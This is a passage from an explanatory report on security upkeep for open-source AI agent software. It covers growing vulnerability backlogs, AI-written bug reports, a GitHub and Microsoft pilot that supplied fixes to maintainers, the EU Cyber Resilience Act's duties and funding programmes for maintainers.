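Most of this is advice, so it doesn't show how many people followed it. One commenter did describe making the agent ask for confirmation before every change.

Installing updates isn't one of the seven types, though some individual suggestions may mention it. The omission is understandable, because most of these measures also help against undiscovered flaws and limit the damage while an operator waits for a fix. But an operator who follows all seven and never updates will still accumulate known flaws.

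Updating doesn't replace these measures either, because a new version normally keeps the operator's old settings. If someone has opened the gateway to the internet or turned off the sandbox, a patch for an unrelated flaw won't change that. Maintainers can sometimes repair unsafe settings in an update, as OpenClaw's did when they replaced Telegram usernames with permanent account numbers. An open gateway is harder to repair automatically, because the operator may have opened it deliberately.

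## Maintainer capacity and the growing backlog of flaws

Operators can install only the fixes that maintainers have time to write, and in 2026 many maintainers ran short of time. AI tools made flaws much easier to find, but a person still had to spend hours checking each report and repairing the code.

### Reports as a queue

If reports arrive faster than a project's maintainers can deal with them, the backlog grows however good the fixes are. The weekly workload is:

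hours needed = reports × (hours to check one + share valid × hours to fix one)

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He said each report creates two to eight hours of unplanned work.

Suppose a project's maintainers have 20 hours a week for security, and need two hours to check a report and another eight to fix a real flaw. These numbers are invented, but two of the table's figures for the share of reports that are valid come from curl, the data-transfer program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of reports in 2025 were legitimate. By April 2026, the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was around 16 per cent.

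| Reports per week | Share valid | Hours needed | Real flaws reported | Real flaws fixed | Weekly growth in unfixed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 48 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 16% | 66 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 50% | 120 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

When 20 reports arrive each week and 5 per cent are valid, people report fewer real flaws than before, but the maintainers still fix fewer than half of them. They spend almost 16 of their 20 hours disproving false reports. After ten weeks, 117 reports are waiting. If the maintainers work through them in order, they won't look at a serious flaw reported at that point for 14 weeks.

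Better reports make the backlog of real flaws grow faster, because each valid report adds eight hours of repair work. They also make screening a less effective remedy. A 15-minute check of each report that weeded out four-fifths of the invalid ones would cut the workload from 48 hours to about 23 if 5 per cent of reports were valid, but only from 120 to 109 if half were.

Delays also lengthen before a project is overloaded. For a queue with random arrivals and random handling times, a standard formula gives the average time from report to completion:

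average time = 1 / (reports the maintainers can handle per week − reports arriving per week)

The maintainers in the first row can handle 3.33 reports a week. If two arrive each week, each report takes about five days on average, but if three arrive, each takes three weeks on average. A volunteer project can therefore slow down sharply after a small increase in reports.

### What maintainers say about AI-written reports

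In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says junk submissions grew so intense in 2025 and early 2026 that he closed the project's bug bounty on 1 February. He reopened submissions a month later without cash rewards, according to Axios. By 3 April, he said in a comment quoted by Willison, he was getting less junk but many more reports, a lot of them very good, and was spending hours a day on them.

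Stenberg has also written that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all of which involved AI to some extent. In May, he said that all vulnerabilities found in curl over the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the most recent high-severity one dated from October 2023. Maintainers still have to check each report to determine how severe the flaw is.

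Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload, since people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find the same flaws. Even a correct duplicate can waste a maintainer's time. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a news report in which Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, said duplicate AI reports had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including some agent frameworks. One language model labelled the reports, a second repeated the work, and three people examined the disagreements. The share of reports with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7 per cent in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because reporters don't always disclose that they used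 AI. Most of these reports were about ordinary bugs, so the study is weaker evidence about the private security reports that curl receives.

Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had accepted or rejected, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter. The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug, whereas using AI to write the report made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected 23.53 per cent of AI-made reproducers (steps or programs that trigger a bug), compared with 5.14 per cent of others.

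Maintainers gave more attention to reports of bugs that a person had run into and used AI to investigate. These reports received 0.46 more maintainer actions, such as testing the bug or reviewing a patch, than comparable reports, while reports of bugs that AI had discovered received 0.93 fewer. Maintainers may be sensibly putting bugs that affect users first, or they may be neglecting real flaws because AI found them. Either explanation would fit these counts.

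Careful reporting seems to help. The researchers submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs, with checked reproducers and a person responsible for each report. Maintainers had accepted 37 (69.81 per cent), rejected two and not yet decided on 14. The acceptance rate in the main dataset was 25.51 per cent, but security researchers testing their own advice are not typical reporters.

Many projects have responded by making it harder to submit reports and code. GitHub's *Structured forms for private vulnerability reports* describes a form that asks for a reproducible proof of concept. Maintainers can also cap the number of code changes each user has open or refuse outside changes entirely, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) notes that Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to invitation-only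 contributions. Such limits protect maintainers' time but can also turn away a stranger who has found a serious flaw. A form that asks for proof seems less likely to do that than a ban on outside contributions, although AI can also produce convincing proofs that don't work.

### What the 9,200 unpatched CVEs measure

The main estimate of the backlog in agent software comes from a July 2026 survey of 116 projects for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and several other agent projects. In it, Boysel counted about 9,200 unpatched CVEs in June, roughly 2.6 times as many as in December 2025. That implies about 3,500 in December and average growth of 17 per cent a month. The 34 projects in the "Frameworks & Infrastructure" group averaged about 137 each and together accounted for around half the total.

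Boysel doesn't define "unpatched CVE". The survey links the increase to automated scanning and the frameworks' large totals to their "complex dependency graphs", so the count probably includes known flaws in dependencies. If so, the total is much less alarming than it sounds:

- One flaw can count many times. If 30 projects use the same vulnerable version of a library, a single CVE could add 30 to the total.
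- The library's maintainers may already have fixed the flaw, leaving each project only to install and test the new version.
- Some projects may never call the vulnerable code.

The total therefore doesn't mean there are 9,200 separate flaws that still need someone to write a fix. It also isn't comparable to OpenClaw's waves of advisories, which concern flaws in the project's own code.

The backlog's growth may be more informative than its total, provided the foundation counted the same way throughout. But a backlog can grow because flaws arrive faster or because maintainers fix them more slowly, and the survey doesn't separate the two. Faster arrivals probably explain much of the growth, since Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published flaws in software generally had more than doubled in 2026.

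Projects with a large backlog can still be quick at everyday work. Finished applications, such as coding agents, closed issues in about two weeks and merged pull requests in about two days. Frameworks were close to the median for all groups. "Foundations & Protocols" took just under five weeks to close an issue and about eight days to merge a pull request, probably because people discuss a shared standard at length before changing it. That group also had the fewest unpatched CVEs per repository, perhaps partly because a specification contains little code and needs few dependencies.

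These times exclude issues that are still open. In *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts*, Streed describes sorting through more than 900 open issues at Prefect, a company-backed workflow tool in the survey. Many were probably out of date. Old issues also mislead contributors' AI agents, which may look for bugs that no longer exist.

### Process scores and paid staff

The survey's "Operations & Safety" projects had the highest average security score, 91 per cent, yet still had a sizeable backlog. Process scores measure good practices, such as having a disclosure policy, whereas a backlog depends on how many flaws people report and how many hours maintainers have to fix them. A project can have a clear policy and a private reporting form but only one overworked volunteer to handle the reports. Good practices can even lengthen the backlog, because a well-advertised private channel makes it easier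 to send reports. Researchers are now using GitHub's private channel "at record scale", according to Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*.

Boysel also measured how much each project depends on a few contributors. The calculation starts with the smallest group of people or organisations that did at least half the work:

risk = group's share of contributions / number of contributors in the group

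The risk is 0.8 if one company does 80 per cent of the work, but 0.13 if it takes four companies to reach 52 per cent. LangChain and Prefect were among the popular projects that relied heavily on one organisation, while MCP and goose, an agent hosted by the foundation, drew on a broader mix of organisations.

The score reflects what could happen if a company lost interest, but not how many hours it pays for now. A company might employ a dozen engineers who answer reports during working hours, while four organisations that share a project might each contribute a little spare time. The company-run project would have the worse score but probably the shorter queue of reports, at least until the company reassigned those engineers. Dependence on one company also doesn't necessarily mean poor governance. LangChain met all the governance and legal checks in the survey, while OpenHands, which has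 a broader group of contributors, did not meet them all.

The foundation recommends that important projects consider joining a neutral foundation "such as AAIF", meaning itself. It has an interest in that advice, and the survey doesn't show that joining would shrink a backlog. MCP may have a broad mix of contributors because many companies need a shared protocol, and they might have contributed wherever it was hosted. Joining a neutral foundation could still stop one company from controlling a project, but someone would have to pay for more maintainer hours.

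The best-known figures on pay come from a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of corporate customers. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60 per cent of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists. According to *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout*, paid maintainers spent 13 per cent of their time on security, compared with 10 per cent for unpaid ones, and were 55 per cent more likely to adopt important security practices.

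The difference in hours could be much larger than those percentages suggest. Thirteen per cent of a 40-hour week is about five hours, while 10 per cent of a volunteer's ten-hour week is one hour. Pay may not be the cause, because companies may choose to pay maintainers who already take security seriously. The survey also covers open source in general. It predates the 2026 surge in reports, so the time maintainers spend on security may have changed a lot since.

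### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, published results from a pilot that tried to reduce the work each report creates for maintainers. The pilot built on MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes as a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents that find possible flaws, debate them and try to prove that an attack works. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

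商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific repair for each real flaw.
4. The team sent the results privately to the maintainers.

Two of the six projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are agent software. The others are the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, the image tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

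In a May test on code with 21 planted flaws, MDASH had found all of them with no false alarms. The pilot's reduction from thousands of findings to 99 suggests that real projects are messier, but those figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because the team also removed duplicates and may have dropped minor problems.

The manual checks took about two days per project. That is roughly an hour of work for each report sent if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked for two days. At the same rate, checking all 116 projects in the foundation's survey would take about a year for one person on the lower estimate, or for seven people on the higher one. A large technology company could afford either, though projects would need new checks as their code changed.

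The sponsors reported these results themselves, and Microsoft announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time. All six projects had already received money from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have been unusually willing and able to respond. The published totals don't show how the two agent projects did, or whether maintainers had rejected any of the 44 reports without a fix. The pilot shows that careful filtering can produce reports that maintainers act on, but it doesn't show how much faster filtering makes them act, because there was no comparison group of similar projects that received ordinary reports.

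Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends model-generated reports that nobody has reviewed to projects that opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). A project with paid security staff might prefer to get a rough report right away than wait for a checked one, especially if attackers could find the same flaw. For a volunteer who is already behind, the reports would mostly add to the backlog.

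### Does a supplied fix remove the bottleneck?

A Netty maintainer who took part in the pilot said that fixing flaws depended on maintainers' limited time and that finding them was no longer the bottleneck. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before repair could begin, and that checked reports with suggested repairs had made the work much more efficient.

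The queue example shows why the repair matters more than the check once reports are good. Suppose ten real flaws still arrive each week and maintainers still have 20 hours. A checked report takes 45 minutes to read, and a supplied fix takes two hours to review and test instead of eight hours to write:

| What maintainers receive | Hours needed | Flaws fixed per week | Weekly growth in unfixed flaws |
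|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unchecked reports, half of them valid | 120 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 checked reports without fixes | 88 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 checked reports with fixes | 28 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

Supplying the fixes more than triples the number of flaws repaired each week, but the backlog still grows because the maintainers don't have enough time to review every fix. To keep up, they would have to review and test each one in an hour and a quarter. A poor fix might save no time, since a maintainer who finds a mistake in it may have to start again.

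Real projects show the same pressure on review. In *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line*, Olson (2026), who maintains the database Valkey, says that commits rose by 55 per cent in one six-month release cycle while the volume of incoming code rose by 500 per cent. If both figures cover the same contributions, the average commit became nearly four times as large. In one company-run project, Microsoft found that 67.9 per cent of its coding agent's 878 pull requests succeeded, compared with 87.1 per cent of those by its human staff. The agent and the staff worked on different kinds of tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but somebody still had to deal with the agent's unsuccessful pull requests.

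Results from the security company Trail of Bits suggest that writing acceptable fixes is also still a bottleneck. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) argues that the laborious work now comes after discovery, in confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept. Across 70 codebases, the company counts 1,357 confirmed bugs, 466 merged fixes and 213 fixes awaiting a decision. That leaves about half of the confirmed bugs without a merged or pending fix, although one fix may cover several bugs and some bugs may not need one.

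A tested fix spares maintainers much of the repair work, so review becomes the main limit on how quickly flaws get fixed. Sponsors can speed up review by keeping each change small and including tests. But they can't safely make the final decision unless the project gives them authority to accept changes, because a bad patch to a popular framework could harm everyone who installs it. Hiring or training another trusted reviewer may help a project more than sending it many more patches.

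After review, a fix still has to be released. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes hadn't reached an official release by mid-November. A sponsor that wants to protect users should also offer to help with testing, backports and the release, and count a flaw as resolved only when users can install the fix.

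## Legal duties: who must fix, report and pay

Companies that sell products built on open-source agents could provide some of the help maintainers lack, and EU law is starting to require some of that help. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to anyone who supplies such a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even from abroad. An agent that people download and run is a software product, so the Act can cover it even though the Act isn't specific to AI.

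### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. An open-source steward is an organisation other than a manufacturer that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. People who only contribute code to a project that others control have no duties.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the people responsible for open-source software are those who publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. These people are usually the maintainers.

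| Duty | Manufacturer | Steward | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check components before using them | Yes | No | No |
| Report component flaws upstream and share fixes | Yes | No | No |
| Fix flaws throughout a support period | Yes | No | No |
| Have a security policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report exploited flaws to the authorities | Yes | Yes, if involved in development | No |
| Pay fines for breaking the rules | Yes | No | No |

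Article 13 contains the duties most likely to spread fixes. Before using someone else's component, a manufacturer must take care that it won't compromise the product. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, suggest four checks:

- whether the component has a CE marking, by which its manufacturer declares that it meets EU rules
- whether it gets regular security updates
- whether public databases list any flaws in it
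- whether it passes additional security tests

A manufacturer doesn't have to do all four checks, and how much checking it should do depends on the risk. Free components will often lack a CE marking because stewards aren't allowed to use one. A database search alone could miss a flaw whose advisory is published late, as happened with LangChain.

If a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maintainers and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainers. It must keep handling flaws, including those in components, for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Some sellers will probably argue for a shorter period because agent software changes so quickly.

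The Act's first annex also requires secure default settings and, where applicable, automatic security updates that users can turn off. A company that sells an agent with its sandbox switched off may therefore have to justify that choice. The Act doesn't oblige operators to install fixes, so it influences whether they do mainly through automatic updates.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into these rules. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to obey hidden instructions, but no patch removes that tendency completely. Orrick explains that, under the guidance, a manufacturer may have to change a product's design or functions if it can't adequately address a risk in other ways. How strictly regulators will apply this guidance to agents is unclear, but it could give sellers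 a reason to turn on defences that frameworks leave optional.

Stewards have much lighter duties and don't have to write fixes themselves. They must write a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities on request, and report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development.

### The dispute over commercial activity

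Open-source developers objected strongly to the Commission's first proposal in 2022. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French free-software site LinuxFr, Fermigier (2026) says they objected mainly to the phrase "commercial activity". Many projects give their software away but accept donations, sponsorship or support fees, and their maintainers feared that taking this money would legally make them manufacturers. The Python Software Foundation warned in 2023 that it might become financially liable for products containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from them.

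Before adopting the Act in 2024, lawmakers added the category of steward, which carries lighter duties and no fines. They also excluded contributors who don't control a project. They specified that hosting software in a public repository or package registry doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially, and that a company's funding doesn't by itself make a project commercial.

The July guidance goes further. These are its main tests, as described by Orrick and Open Source For You:

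| Arrangement | Does it make the software commercial? |
|---|---|
| Charging for the software | Yes |
| Requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability | Yes |
| Requiring a donation for access or essential updates | Yes |
| Using the software to make money from other products or services | It can |
| Accepting voluntary donations | No |
| Accepting sponsorship or public funding | Not by itself |
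| Selling optional support, training or consultancy separately | Not by itself |

The guidance is more lenient than the recitals on two points. Recital 15 lists charging more than cost for technical support and accepting donations that exceed costs as possible signs of commercial activity. Under the guidance, optional paid support doesn't put free software on the market, and a donation link is acceptable even if the donations exceed the costs.

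That generosity may not last, because the guidance isn't binding. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), acknowledged that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Fermigier points out a similar problem with companies that sell one edition of their software and give away another. The guidance allows such a company to be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one, but Fermigier argues that neither the English nor the French text supports this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to stop a manufacturer of one product from being the steward of another. The French text, which has equal legal force, refers to "the" manufacturer, so it seems to rule out holding both roles only for the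 same product.

### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. A severe incident includes one that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
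|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the full notification |

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This could help operators who don't follow advisories, although the Act sets no deadline in hours for informing users.

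The Langflow attacks of March 2026 happened before the reporting duty began, but they show how the deadlines could matter. Suppose the duty had already applied to a company selling a product that contained Langflow, and the company had learned of an attack on the afternoon of 18 March. It would have had to send the authorities an early warning by the next afternoon, a day before the CVE record appeared, and the full notification by 21 March, four days before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

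The law firm guide *CRA reporting obligations*, from Addleshaw Goddard, says the reporting duty still applies after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, though manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. According to Fermigier, a flaw in a dependency counts only if the product contains the vulnerable code and an attacker can reach it. Most of the 9,200 unpatched CVEs in Boysel's survey would therefore not trigger a report unless attackers were exploiting them in a product on sale.

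Early reporting creates a security risk, because more people learn about flaws that have no fix. Lawmakers tried to limit this risk by letting the national team delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, such as while the finder and the maintainers are coordinating disclosure.

There is little evidence yet on how well the system works. ENISA's first technical report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028. When the reporting platform opened, companies had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and couldn't attach files, according to Fermigier. The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, but OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the platform didn't offer this at launch.

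Lack of awareness may be a bigger problem than the form. According to OpenSSF's podcast summary *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026), three-quarters of North American technology companies are unaware of the Act.

Most of the other duties, including those of stewards, start on 11 December 2027. Companies preparing for that date still lack harmonised standards, the technical rules they can follow to be presumed compliant. The EU had published none by mid-September 2026, according to Fermigier. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timetable schedules some for as late as 30 October 2027, six weeks before the duties start.

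The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, describes a second round of standards for products outside the Act's special high-risk categories. Most agent tools probably fall outside those categories. Companies can comply without a standard, but they have to work out for themselves what is sufficient.

### Four cases

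A hobbyist who publishes an agent on GitHub for free and accepts voluntary donations has no duties under the Act, even if thousands of companies use the agent. An individual can't be a steward either, because a steward must be a legal entity. Most open-source projects have no company or foundation behind them, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, so many will be in this position. If the hobbyist also sells a paid edition, the Act applies only to that edition.

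The answer could change if a foundation takes over the project, as happened with OpenClaw. The foundation would probably be a steward if companies that build the agent into their products regularly contributed code or money, because the recitals treat such contributions as a sign that software is intended for commercial use.

The specification for a foundation-hosted protocol like MCP is a document, so it probably isn't a product. The official development kits are software that companies build into products, and the foundation hosting them is probably their steward. It is less clear whether a company whose employees do much of the development would also be a steward.

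As a steward, the foundation would need a policy that encourages secure development, but it could probably comply without changing the disputed way MCP's kits launch local servers. Companies that sell products containing the kits would have to deal with the risk themselves.

**A company's free framework with a paid service.** The answer depends on what the company sells:

| What the company charges for | Likely status of the free framework |
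|---|---|
| Optional support or training | Not on the market, with the company probably its steward |
| A separate paid edition | Not on the market, with the company its steward and the manufacturer of the paid edition |
| A cloud service that the framework promotes or relies on | Uncertain, but the company could be its manufacturer |

The cloud service raises the question of whether the company is using the framework to make money from something else. The answer seems less likely to be yes if the framework works equally well with rival services than if it is of little use without the company's own.

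This difference can determine whether a company must report an attack. Microsoft Agent Framework is free, and Microsoft sells cloud services that developers can use with it. Someone uploaded malicious versions of the framework in November 2026. As its manufacturer, Microsoft would have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, but as a steward it would have had no duty to report until December 2027.

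A company that sells a desktop assistant made from the hobbyist's agent, the protocol's kits and the free framework is clearly a manufacturer. It is responsible for the whole product, but it doesn't have to make each component comply separately. If the hobbyist abandons the agent two years into a five-year support period, the company has to repair or replace that code for the remaining three years.

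If the assistant uses another company's language model over the internet, the model probably isn't part of the product, because remote processing counts only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. The manufacturer would still have to consider the model in its risk assessment. The Act also puts general-purpose smart home assistants in a category with stricter checks, which might include an agent that controls lights and locks.

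### Web services

If the same company offered its assistant only through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act generally wouldn't apply, because customers would have no software to install. The separate NIS2 Directive covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies (roughly 50 or more employees). It governs how they manage security risks, but doesn't include the Act's specific duty to share component fixes with maintainers.

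Adding a phone app could change the answer. The app would be a product, and the company's online service would be part of that product if the app needed the service to perform any of its functions.

This distinction weakens the Act's effect on agents, because many companies run open-source frameworks on their own servers and sell only access. They can fix a flaw in a private copy without sharing the fix, while a company that sells the same software for customers to install will have to share it from December 2027. The difference might encourage some companies to stop offering downloads, although hosting costs money and some customers insist on running their own copy.

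### Compensation for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer could be liable for harm caused by missing security updates.

Article 2 of the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim compensation from the company but not from the volunteer who wrote the software. The hobbyist in the first case therefore shouldn't have to pay if a flaw in their agent harms a customer of the business in the fourth.

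Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's Product Liability Directive covers software used over the internet, so sellers can't avoid it by moving an agent to a website. But it covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly injury, property damage and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Someone might have a claim if a commercial assistant deleted their family photos, but probably not if it paid an attacker's invoice, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. Many prompt injection attacks cause such losses, so the directive gives sellers only a limited incentive to prevent them.

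### The EU's AI Act

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules. A company that turned an open-source framework into a tool for screening job applicants would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, the framework's developers would not have to sign an agreement to give that company information and technical help.

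The transparency rules can also apply to free agents. For example, the developer of an assistant that messages people on its user's behalf may have to make sure the recipients know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The AI Act's open-source exemption is narrower than the Cyber Resilience Act's in its treatment of paid support. Recital 103 of the AI Act counts paid technical support as a way of making money from an open-source component, which can disqualify the component from the Act's exemptions. A company that sells only support could therefore be commercial under the AI Act even if it is non-commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act's guidance.

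A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements, and documents this properly, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. In June, the Commission was aiming to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the two laws fit together.

### The United States

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair or deceptive to consumers. In January 2022, it warned companies that it might take legal action if they failed to fix a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source component. This pressures commercial users of open-source software to fix their own systems, but does not require them to send fixes back to the projects.

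The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law making software companies liable for insecure products. It argued that open-source developers shouldn't be held responsible when a company builds their components into its product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems.

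### Will companies send their fixes upstream?

The duty to share fixes starts in December 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Some improvement is likely. Most open-source licences let a company fix its own copy and keep the fix private, but manufacturers will lose that option for security flaws in components of products they sell in the EU. The Act also makes it easier to adopt fixes from upstream, because a security update that doesn't change a product's purpose normally isn't a "substantial modification" and so doesn't require the manufacturer to assess the whole product again. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, a response from the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition, welcomes clarifications on this point.

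Cost should also push companies to get their fixes accepted upstream. The OpenSSF podcast summary puts the cost of maintaining private forks at $250,000 per release, which would be $5 million over a five-year support period with four releases a year. The figure isn't specific to agents, and the guest was from Red Hat, which promotes working upstream. But even a much lower cost would give companies a reason to do so.

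But a company can comply without getting its fix accepted. It has to share the code or documentation, but it doesn't have to adapt the fix to the project's current version, write tests or answer reviewers' questions. Suppose a company sells a product based on version 1 of a framework whose maintainers have moved on to version 3. The company fixes version 1, sends the maintainers the code and releases its own product. The maintainers may have to rewrite the fix to use it, and the company can keep patching its private fork for the rest of the support period. If five companies do this, there could be five forks with different fixes for the same flaw.

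Long support periods could encourage this, because few agent projects will maintain an old version for five years, and a manufacturer whose customers depend on that version may prefer patching it to upgrading. The Act does let manufacturers fix only their latest version, as long as customers can move to it for free and don't have to pay to change their own systems. Those conditions are easier to meet for a phone app than for an agent connected to a company's databases and internal tools.

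Volunteers could also get more messages, because Article 13(6) contains no exception for flaws that someone else has already reported. If 50 companies reported the same flaw and each message took 15 minutes to handle, the maintainers would spend 12.5 hours on them. Companies may also ask for security documents, or for urgent answers while facing their own 24-hour deadline. OpenSSF stresses that the manufacturer remains responsible in such cases. An unpaid maintainer with no duties under the Act can decline to help, though many will feel obliged to answer.

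A shared security assessment could reduce the repeated questions. Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which someone assesses an open-source project once and manufacturers use the result in their own checks. Companies or governments could pay for the assessment, so maintainers needn't. No programme exists yet, and in June 2026 the Commission was still waiting for a consultant's final report on the idea.

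Companies could do much of this without waiting for the Commission. Those that depend on the same framework could agree on one contact to report each flaw, prepare a fix for the current version and help test it. The Act doesn't require them to do this or to pay the maintainers who review the fix. Fermigier lists who pays maintainers among the issues the law leaves open.

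## Funding, foundations and purchasing rules

Some companies and governments voluntarily pay for part of maintainers' security work. Foundations, registries and large customers can also influence projects by attaching conditions to something a project or its seller wants.

### Who pays

Money mostly affects the early stages, when maintainers check a report, accept a fix and publish a release. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security work on widely used open-source software. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). In 2025 it put $5.8 million into 14 projects (OpenSSF, 2026), an average of about $414,000 each, which is enough to employ someone.

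Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* requires projects to have an approved open-source licence and publish monthly progress reports. The agreements contain few fixed milestones, but further funding depends on progress. Applications open in the first month of each quarter, and the money arrives in the third. Maintainers who are overwhelmed by incoming reports in February therefore can't apply until April or expect payment before June.

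GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives much smaller sums to many more projects. Each receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week security course and the rest at check-ins six and twelve months later. Recipients include the agent projects OpenClaw, LangChain, Deep Agents and n8n-MCP, which took part in the fund's fourth session. GitHub describes that session in *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026).

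Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spends public money on shared digital infrastructure. *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by Groh and Krakenbürger, puts the agency's investments at over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies during its first two years, an average of roughly €390,000 each. When Germany had no approved budget for 2025, the agency warned in *Applications Open* that funding decisions could take several months longer.

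Industry coalitions offer staff as well as money. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that at least five appeared within about two months in 2026. The broadest is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several banks and others. Each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Akrites has just over 20 founding members, so they would lend between 20 and a little over 200 engineers in total.

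| Programme | Money or staff | Recipients | Main conditions | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega | $5.8 million in 2025 | 14 projects | Open licence, public monthly reports | Audits of LangChain, AutoGPT and others |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | About $1.9 million over four sessions | 188 projects | Three-week course, two later check-ins | OpenClaw, LangChain, AutoGPT and others |
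| Sovereign Tech Agency | Over €23.5 million, 2022 to late 2024 | More than 60 technologies | Application against published criteria | Not a focus |
| Akrites | One to ten engineers and a fee from each member | Critical open-source packages | Confidential handling of flaws | No list published at launch |

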